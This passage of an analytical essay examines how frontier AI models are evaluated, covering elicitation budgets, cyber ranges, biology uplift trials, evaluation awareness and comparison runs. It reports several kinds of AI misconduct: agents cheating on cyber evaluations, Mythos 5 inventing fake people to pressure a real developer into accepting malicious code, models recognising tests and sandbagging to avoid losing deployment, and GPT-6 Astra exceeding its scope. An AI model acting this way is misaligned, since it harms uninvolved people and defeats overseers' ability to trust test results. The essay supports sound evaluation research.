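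Reporting has since improved in places. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all predate it, and found the lists of elicitation conditions underdeveloped in all three. In 2026, SecureBio published its own account of GPT-5.5's performance, and OpenAI's report on that model stated how large a gain on one biochemistry test would prompt further investigation. But in March 2026 AISI found that organisations still reported limits on tokens, turns and cost inconsistently.

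### The ceiling or a named actor

Many evaluators think a test should measure the best performance that anyone could get from the model. Attackers share prompts and scaffolds, and tokens get cheaper, so a gang may later be able to do what only a government could afford at launch. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have uncovered hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. AISI's protocol also calls for rigorous testing of models "at the upper limit of their abilities".

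The rival view is that a test should supply only what a named actor could afford. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, argue for comparing models at fixed costs. They are mainly concerned with defenders' budgets, but criminals have budgets too. On Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On a set of defensive investigations, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

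Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the same hacking challenges because it refused all 117 attempts. An attacker with two dollars would get more from DeepSeek's model, however capable Fable may be when it doesn't refuse.

The upper limit of a model's abilities is also very hard to find. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set a bound without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

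Naming an actor has a different weakness, because whoever chooses the actor can largely choose the result. A developer eager to launch could name an amateur with a $20 budget. The approach also fits poorly when the danger is a model acting on its own. In that case, *Declare and Justify* argues, evaluators would have to get close to the model's "true limit", not just outdo human attackers. Nobody knows how to show that they have come that close.

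### Stating the actor, the budget and the date

The two camps can use the same data if they agree on what they want to know. The question "Did the test use enough elicitation?" has no answer. They could instead ask a question that is answerable, at least in principle, such as whether the criminal group from the office example, with two competent programmers and $3,000 for computing, could steal such a file within a year of the model's release.

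The institute can give the model to two engineers of similar skill, let them use publicly available scaffolds, and measure success at several budgets. Irregular's preferred measure is cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Token limit | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
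| 2 million | $0.50 | 0.1% | $500 |
| 10 million | $2.50 | 1% | $250 |
| 50 million | $10 | 5% | $200 |
| 200 million | $40 | 8% | $500 |

A group that can attack many similar companies would do best with 50 million tokens per attempt. Its $3,000 would pay for 300 attempts and produce about 15 thefts. A group with only one chance at one company should use 200 million tokens, regardless of cost per success, because that gives the attempt the highest chance of succeeding.

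The date also affects what the group can afford. If the price of tokens falls by three quarters within a year, $10 will buy 200 million tokens instead of 50 million. The bottom row then shows what the group could do at the end of the year for $10 per attempt, or $125 per success. Supporters of the ceiling can use the bottom row and ask for more rows beneath it, while supporters of a named actor can use the row that the actor could afford. McFadyen and colleagues likewise regard high budgets as informative about well-resourced attackers and low budgets as informative about weaker ones.

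Getting results for lower budgets costs little. Kassianik and colleagues got their result for a budget of $0.80 by checking which of the $2.10 runs had succeeded by the time they had spent $0.80. However, the models had no information about their budgets, and a model with that information might use a small budget more economically. The results could therefore understate what an attacker with little money can achieve.

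### Scaffolds that nobody has built

Testing with a larger budget accounts for future drops in token prices, but not for future improvements in scaffolds. Starace's results don't establish that scaffolds will matter less as models improve. Even if a model's performance plateaus with today's scaffold, it could improve with next year's. For example, a new compaction method could let the model use tokens that it now wastes.

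Developers can add a safety margin, but they have little basis for choosing its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework at only 25% for describing how its assessments account for later improvements, and recommended more detail on the methods and forecasts behind its margin.

Evaluators could roughly estimate how much better scaffolds will raise scores by running an old model with a current scaffold. If a model that scored 20% at its release in 2025 scores 35% with the best scaffold of 2026, a margin of less than 15 points for the next year would look optimistic. Evaluators would need to repeat this with several models and kinds of task, using tasks that were unavailable when engineers designed the new scaffold. Even then, the estimate would reflect ordinary progress and could miss a sudden advance. AISI thinks that elicitation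 experiments show promise for forecasting, and it is developing ways to predict performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. Those forecasts would still depend on the scaffold used in the runs.

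## How closely must tasks, environments and participants match real use?

An evaluation can be unrealistic even when the model has a good scaffold and plenty of compute. For example, nobody monitored the institute's office network for intruders, and a laboratory study may recruit students who have little in common with terrorists.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to combine many. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a simulated corporate network and has to steal data from a protected database. This involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering programs. The attack has 32 steps, and McFadyen and colleagues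 explain that evaluators score progress by nine milestones.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished, so a pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished it from a model that failed at the first step. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview.

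Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 3% to 56%. If it succeeds in 3 of 10, the interval is 7% to 65%. The models' scores on isolated challenges are also too close to rank them. Digital Watch reports average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

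*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the parts that involved ordinary office computing. When a model stops partway through a long task, the result is evidence about the step where it stopped, and the later steps remain untested. The newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range.

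### Networks without defenders

AISI acknowledges that its ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalties for actions that would set off security alerts. Defensive software might block a step, for example by stopping a program that collects passwords. Human defenders could respond to an alert by disconnecting a machine or changing the stolen passwords, which would undo steps the model had already completed. Without penalties, a model may take many actions that would set off alerts, so its behaviour on the range is poor evidence about how stealthy it could be.

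Suppose, with invented numbers, that every step carries the same chance of alerting staff, who then stop the attack. In that case

chance of success with defenders = chance of success without them × (1 − chance of discovery per step)^32.

For a model that succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended network, the results would be:

| Chance of discovery per step | Chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed | Chance of success with defenders |
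|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

A score of 6 in 10 on the undefended range is compatible with every row, so nobody can tell from that score alone which row applies. The calculation leaves out failed moves, which could also set off alerts and so lower the figures in the last column. On the other hand, a model told to avoid detection might keep its chance of discovery per step very low.

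AISI keeps its conclusion within this evidence. It says that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network, but that it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The Last Ones may be fairly realistic for a small firm with no security staff and a year of missed software updates, but it is not realistic for a bank. A headline about the model "taking over corporate networks" would leave out that difference.

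The lack of defenders also makes it harder to compare models, because once several models finish an undefended range almost every time, their scores can no longer be used to tell which is the most dangerous. AISI therefore plans ranges with monitoring and people or systems that respond to incidents. These will create a new source of dispute, because the results will depend on how good the defenders are. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that defenders will have AI too. A range defended by an inattentive analyst without AI tools might therefore represent real conditions in 2024 better than those in 2027.

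Evaluators also need to check how a model succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the model in the office example gets the protected file from the software that scores the test, it has used a route that would not exist at a real company. That success belongs in a report on the model's tendencies, but it is not evidence that the model can steal from a finance server.

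### Testing on real systems

Some teams avoid the problem of artificial flaws by looking for real ones. AISI spent two weeks using models to hunt for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy engineers use to try out changes. It found and fixed several problems. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly events where teams used models to scan the government's public code, on the grounds that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

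Nobody planted these flaws to suit the test, so a success is hard to dismiss as artificial. But the people running the models had permission and inside knowledge, so their results represent defenders searching their own systems much better than they represent a criminal who has to get in from outside and stay hidden. Evaluators also don't know how many flaws a real system contains, so they can't tell how many a model missed, whereas they know exactly how many steps a model completed on The Last Ones.

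Greater realism can also be dangerous. In July 2026, for example, agents working on AISI's cyber ranges targeted real people. Biology studies face even stricter limits, because no ethical study can ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers who study biological weapons use proxy tasks, which require similar skills but have a harmless result. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether a model with that score would help an untrained person do laboratory work.

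*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt to find out, a trial that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

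The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI access having cut people's chances of completing all three tasks by about three quarters or having multiplied them by about two and a half.

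This imprecision came from the low completion rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It found no significant difference, but this does not show that AI fails to help novices.

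Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

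The result for growing cells depends on the choice that Schwartz and Lellouch described in 1967. The figures above count everyone in their assigned group, including those who gave up. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. A determined attacker would presumably not give up, so the second comparison has some relevance. It is also less reliable, because AI access may have influenced who stayed, and because it was one of several comparisons that could have reached significance by chance.

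*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that each study state the people, tasks, setting and AI system its findings cover. The findings of Hong and colleagues cover untrained adults working alone in a well-equipped laboratory with the chatbots of mid-2025. Success was easier for participants than for a real attacker in some ways, because equipment and materials were free and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help. The low completion rate therefore sets no upper limit on what a small, patient group could do, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

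The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely for people like its participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests planning such studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. The trial's interval excludes an increase that large. But a smaller increase might still matter, and nobody has established that even a twofold increase is safe. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold increase in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

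### Novices at a computer

A study published the same month gave a much more alarming impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. All the work took place on a computer. Some novices could use AI models and others had only the internet.

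| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of computer-based tasks |
| Result without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| Estimated effect (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

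Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If people without AI were right exactly 5% of the time, people with AI would be right about 3.6 times as often, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3. That is still a large effect, but on this scale the intervals of the two studies overlap slightly.

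On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices with AI scored 0.277, novices without it scored 0.051, and experts without it scored 0.222. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample, so the scores don't show that a novice with a chatbot can match a virologist at work.

The written and multiple-choice tasks, which make up six of the eight sets, were also done by only ten of the participants, none of whom had a scientific background. They alternated between working with and without AI, which helps to control for differences in ability, but ten people are still a narrow sample. Some participants had experience testing and prompting language models, and may have got more out of them than most novices would.

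### Why the two studies differ

The choice of models cannot explain much of the difference, because both groups of researchers used leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. This is plausible because someone who has to judge whether cells look healthy may learn more from a demonstration than from text. Both groups of participants in the laboratory trial also named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

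But the trial's detailed results don't fit a simple split between digital and physical work. AI appeared to help most with growing cells, which requires steady hands and clean technique. It helped least with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which participants could do entirely at a keyboard. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not spot the errors.

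A better explanation is that errors had different consequences in the two studies. On a written test, a participant who answers a question wrongly loses one mark and moves on. In the laboratory, an undetected mistake in the choice of DNA ruins days of later work. A model that is right most of the time can therefore do very well on a written test and still leave most users unable to complete the laboratory work. If a job has ten stages and the model's advice is right 80% of the time at each, a user who never catches an error has an 11% chance of finishing.

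The materials given to the comparison group also made a difference. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI on one long virology task, where people without AI scored 0.582 and people with it scored 0.534. They attribute this to having given all participants the key scientific paper, which meant participants had to read rather than search for the right information, so the AI had less to add. Participants in this task resemble an attacker who has already found the paper, while those in the other tasks resemble one who doesn't know what to look for, so a critic could fairly ask which version is realistic.

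The choice of comparison can even prevent a trial from answering its question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the company's new Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift", but the trial could not measure how much either model added, because every participant had one. It was better suited to showing whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, although Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. If both groups' plans scored badly against Reflection's list of 14 requirements, that would be some evidence for the narrower claim that such novices could not produce a sound plan in five hours.

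### Which novices, and which experts?

"Novice" covers a wide range of people, and the evidence conflicts on who gains most from AI. The biosecurity review argues that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed the benefit in the cell-growing task, but they had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so their trial had little chance of detecting an effect.

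A trial of hacking skills suggested the opposite. RAND researchers, working for AISI, gave 157 people three simulated multi-stage attacks to carry out between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices but only 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

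The novices' gains were largest on the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave beginners basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, a model could increase the number of people who attempt attacks without making any of them much more effective. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half needed at least three more requests to get past them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, but some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

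Results for beginners and technical users should therefore stay separate. An average of 18 and 5 points would describe neither group. Some threat models concern professional criminals or intelligence officers, and neither group includes them.

### Performance now and performance later

A trial can accurately measure how well people use a model today and still be a bad guide to whether to release it, because people may get much better at using the model in the years after its launch. The interviewee who raised this problem with Paskov and colleagues wanted researchers to distinguish current from later performance and say which one their results addressed. Seven of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews aimed to assess worst-case misuse, for which later performance usually matters more.

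RAND's hacking trial shows how quickly a trial's results can stop matching what newer models and tools can do. After it ended, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models work as agents on a user's computer, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had 2025 models in chatbot form and up to eight hours, and they almost always failed the harder challenges.

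Despite the retest, the first trial may still be right about how little people gained from 2025 chatbots. But RAND published it in May 2026, and by then anyone who read it as a measure of current risk would have been badly misled. No novices took part in the retest, so Sperisen and colleagues had to infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now complete these attacks. The inference is reasonable because they used simple prompts without meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a program froze, though a study with real beginners would make it firmer. Both the model and the way of using it had changed, and the retest cannot show which change mattered more.

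One way to glimpse later performance is to test the model on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They define

uplift ratio = score of people with AI / score of people alone

synergy ratio = score of people with AI / the higher of the two separate scores.

A synergy ratio below 1 means either the person or the model would have done better alone. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model scored 0.492 by itself while novices with AI scored 0.253, for a ratio of about 0.5. These novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the best model's answers. People may learn to do this even if the models don't improve, which is a reason to expect current trials to understate future risk. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, people with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211,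 so the people contributed something.

Results can depend on how people and models divide the work, as well as on whether people have learned when to trust the model. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 raised physicians' diagnostic scores by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues (2025) redesigned the workflow so that the AI produced its own diagnosis and then compared it with the physician's. Accuracy on the same cases rose from 75% with conventional resources to between 82% and 85%. These were separate trials, so differences between the physicians or the AI systems may account for some of the improvement. Even so, evaluators who give novices a chat interface and find little benefit have tested only one way of working with the model, and attackers could develop others.

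In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Their four hours of training may have been too little to teach them to use it well, or the models may have had little more to offer. A follow-up that trained one group for several weeks could help separate these explanations.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier human studies. This would be much faster than recruiting people for every release, but there are still few large studies to fit the formula to. A formula based mainly on written tests would also probably have predicted far too much benefit in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar check for proxy tasks, which is to measure how well performance on one task predicts performance on others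 like it. Their example of an adequate standard is an R² above 0.25, but a proxy that barely met it would leave nearly three quarters of the variation in results unexplained.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can behave differently than it would in real use, even if the test environment is an exact copy of the real one. Apollo Research compares this problem, called evaluation awareness, to the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is observing them.

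Even if evaluators copy a real company's network, down to the names of the staff, the model may still notice signs of a test, such as every email dating from the same afternoon. If it then leaves the finance server alone, the evaluators have learned how it behaves when it suspects a test. Such clues are hard to remove. When AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed environment on its research platform, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research, despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

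A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some results more than others. A model that takes the file has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure is less informative, because the model may have held back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Awareness most affects claims about tendencies, since they concern what the model would do when it thinks the consequences are real.

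Recent Claude models often remark that they may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts, according to Fortune (2025). Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's published tests. These figures cannot be combined into a trend, because the first is a share of transcripts and the second is a relative increase. Both also omit unvoiced suspicions, and *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Mythos recognising tests without saying so.

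Evaluators have already lost some evidence because models can recognise tests. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation of that kind. METR rated the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", partly because artificial temptations are less informative when a model can recognise them.

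It is tempting to treat a high rate of awareness as proof that a model is only pretending to be safe. But the rate alone doesn't show whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, by how much, or in which direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs and recognises the test in 30% of them. Then

10% = 0.7 × rate when unaware + 0.3 × rate when aware.

If the model never misbehaves when it is aware of being tested, its rate when unaware is about 14%, and the test understates the problem. If it misbehaves in 20% of the runs where it is aware, perhaps because it treats them as a game, its rate when unaware is about 6%, and the test overstates the problem.

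The rate of awareness limits how large an understatement can be. In this example, the rate when the model is unaware cannot exceed 14%, but if the model had recognised the test in 90% of runs, it could be as high as 100%. A low rate of awareness is therefore reassuring, provided it includes unspoken suspicions and the aware and unaware runs are otherwise alike. The runs may differ in other ways, because a clumsy scenario could both arouse suspicion and provoke strange behaviour.

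The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. When Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model said it was being tested at the highest rate Apollo had seen, and it called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions and underperformed on purpose to avoid losing its deployment. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, which also counts against the assumption that models always behave better in tests.

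Researchers can test the effect of test awareness more directly by steering, or altering a model's internal activity while it works. According to the digest of Anthropic's tests, suppressing the activity linked to recognising tests made the model more willing to cooperate with harmful requests, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Yet across the six kinds of steering compared, greater awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour. Both findings are hard to interpret because steering may change more than awareness. If they hold up, a test could understate a model's willingness to cooperate with harmful requests while measuring its tendency to deceive fairly accurately. Evaluators would then need to measure the effect of awareness separately for each behaviour.

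## How can a disagreement be tested after the results are in?

Evaluators can settle much of a dispute with a comparison run, which repeats a test with only one disputed condition changed. This often takes many more runs than the original test. An AISI cyber evaluation that went wrong in July 2026 led to several such comparisons, and AISI and Anthropic still disagree about some of the results.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

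To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran agents based on seven models a total of 122 times. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the internet open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

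On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour they stopped all the related runs. Their review found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

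Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried permitted methods first. When those failed, it tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project that it had linked to the target on poor evidence. The model invented people to press the project's developer, a real person with no connection to the test, to approve the code. A human reviewer caught the attempt, and the project never accepted the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

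### A capability test read as a test of tendency

AISI wrote that its test conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public" and that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI said the configurations "did not reflect ordinary deployment". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that Mythos 5 was "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes" and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

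Axios added, citing an unnamed source, that the companies had not fully agreed on the exact procedures and safeguards, leaving it unclear how each side expected tests with internet access to run. Axios was also covering a separate incident at the testing firm Irregular, but the source's description fits AISI's test better because Irregular's models reached the internet by mistake.

Nobody disagreed about what the conditions were, but AISI had chosen them to measure capability and then discovered a tendency. After the incident, people wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would deceive and attack strangers when nobody had told it to, and each condition affects that question differently.

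The missing filters matter little to a claim about the model itself, since removing a filter doesn't give the model a new inclination. They matter much more to a claim about a public product, where a filter might have stopped the attack early. But as far as filters go, AISI's set-up may have been close to what the model's users have. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited partners, without the filters built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5.

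Open internet access is not unusual either, since many coding agents have it, but the task was much further from ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to break into something, the challenge was hard, and errors in some prompts led agents to wrongly believe they could not finish without exceeding the intended scope. Someone who asks Mythos 5 to repair a website gives it no comparable reason to attack a stranger. AISI kept its main conclusion within these limits. It called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", which one bad run can establish, and did not say how common it was.

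### How much nine runs in 43 can show

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. To find which true rates are reasonably compatible with a count like this, statisticians often use Wilson's formula for a 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For Mythos 5, with 9 of 43, the interval is about 11% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with 1 of 35, it is about 0.5% to 15%. Although the intervals overlap, a gap this large between two models with the same true rate would arise only about 2% of the time, provided that the runs were independent.

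Some agents' actions affected later runs. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other things it had created, and later agents found and used them. In its one bad run, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Without the token, GPT-5.6 Sol might have stayed within its limits, in which case its result partly reflects what a different model did.

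Linked runs contain less information than the same number of independent ones. A standard correction is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of runs in each linked group and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 43 runs fell into groups of five with a ρ of 0.5, they would be worth about 14 independent runs, and the interval for Mythos 5 would widen to roughly 8% to 48%. The group size and ρ here are invented, but even moderate links between runs make a big difference.

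Faulty prompts also make the published 21% hard to apply to deployment. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack a prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with faulty instructions. AISI counted those attempts separately from actions on the live internet, so the 7 can't be subtracted from the nine runs with real-world actions. If the ten faulty runs were the only ones among Mythos 5's 43, the rate with sound prompts could be as high as 27% (9 of 33, if all nine runs had sound prompts) or as low as 3% (1 of 33, if eight of the nine had faulty ones). It can't be zero, because AISI says the behaviour sometimes occurred with adequate instructions. The 21% is an average over an accidental mixture of sound and faulty prompts that no deployment has.

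Clean records also need checking, because a small number of clean runs can't rule out a substantial rate of misbehavior. If AISI divided the other 44 runs evenly, each of the five remaining models had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true misbehavior rate as high as 28%. Even if Mythos 5 had behaved well in all 43 of its runs, its true rate could have been as high as about 7%.

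If a behavior doesn't appear in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without the behavior. A company that repeats an alarming test 20 times without seeing the behavior has ruled out only rates above about 14%.

### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose some critics blame the missing filters for an incident like AISI's, while others blame the open internet. Evaluators can run all four combinations of the two conditions, keeping the range, model variant, scaffold, budget and prompt the same. For safety, they would replace the real internet with a simulated one. The table gives invented percentages of runs in which an agent takes a harmful action outside the range.

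| | Internet open | Internet restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters off** | 20% | 2% |
| **Filters on** | 4% | 1% |

If evaluators changed both conditions at once, they would see the rate of harmful runs fall from 20% to 1% without learning why. The full table shows that the effect of the filters depends on internet access, since they lower the rate by 16 percentage points when the internet is open and by only 1 point when it is restricted. The 4% rate is the relevant one for a company whose customers have both filters and internet access. A partner who uses the model without filters should plan for a rate closer to 20%.

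The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates, p₁ and p₂, at the conventional 5% level, evaluators need approximately

runs in each cell = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a rate of 20% from 4% takes about 61 runs per cell, while distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. Disputes over conditions with large effects therefore take few runs to settle, but settling those over small effects may take more runs than the answer is worth, unless the harm in question is very severe.

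The July incident also suggests two precautions. Each run needs its own copy of the simulated internet, so that agents cannot find what earlier agents left behind. Evaluators should alternate between cells, because if they finish one before starting the next, an update to the model's service in between could be mistaken for an effect of the filters.

AISI ran a comparison of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the model simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models generated the response to every command, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. In ten scenarios that had often provoked bad behaviour in early testing, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver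 malicious code to an outside project in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the single sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

If the runs were independent, this is a drop of between 26 and 58 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only ten scenarios, but chance is unlikely to explain a change this large. The result partly supports people who blamed AISI's July instructions, which were also unclear about internet use. However, the model still ignored an explicit limit in about one run in twelve, and it was a different model from Mythos 5.

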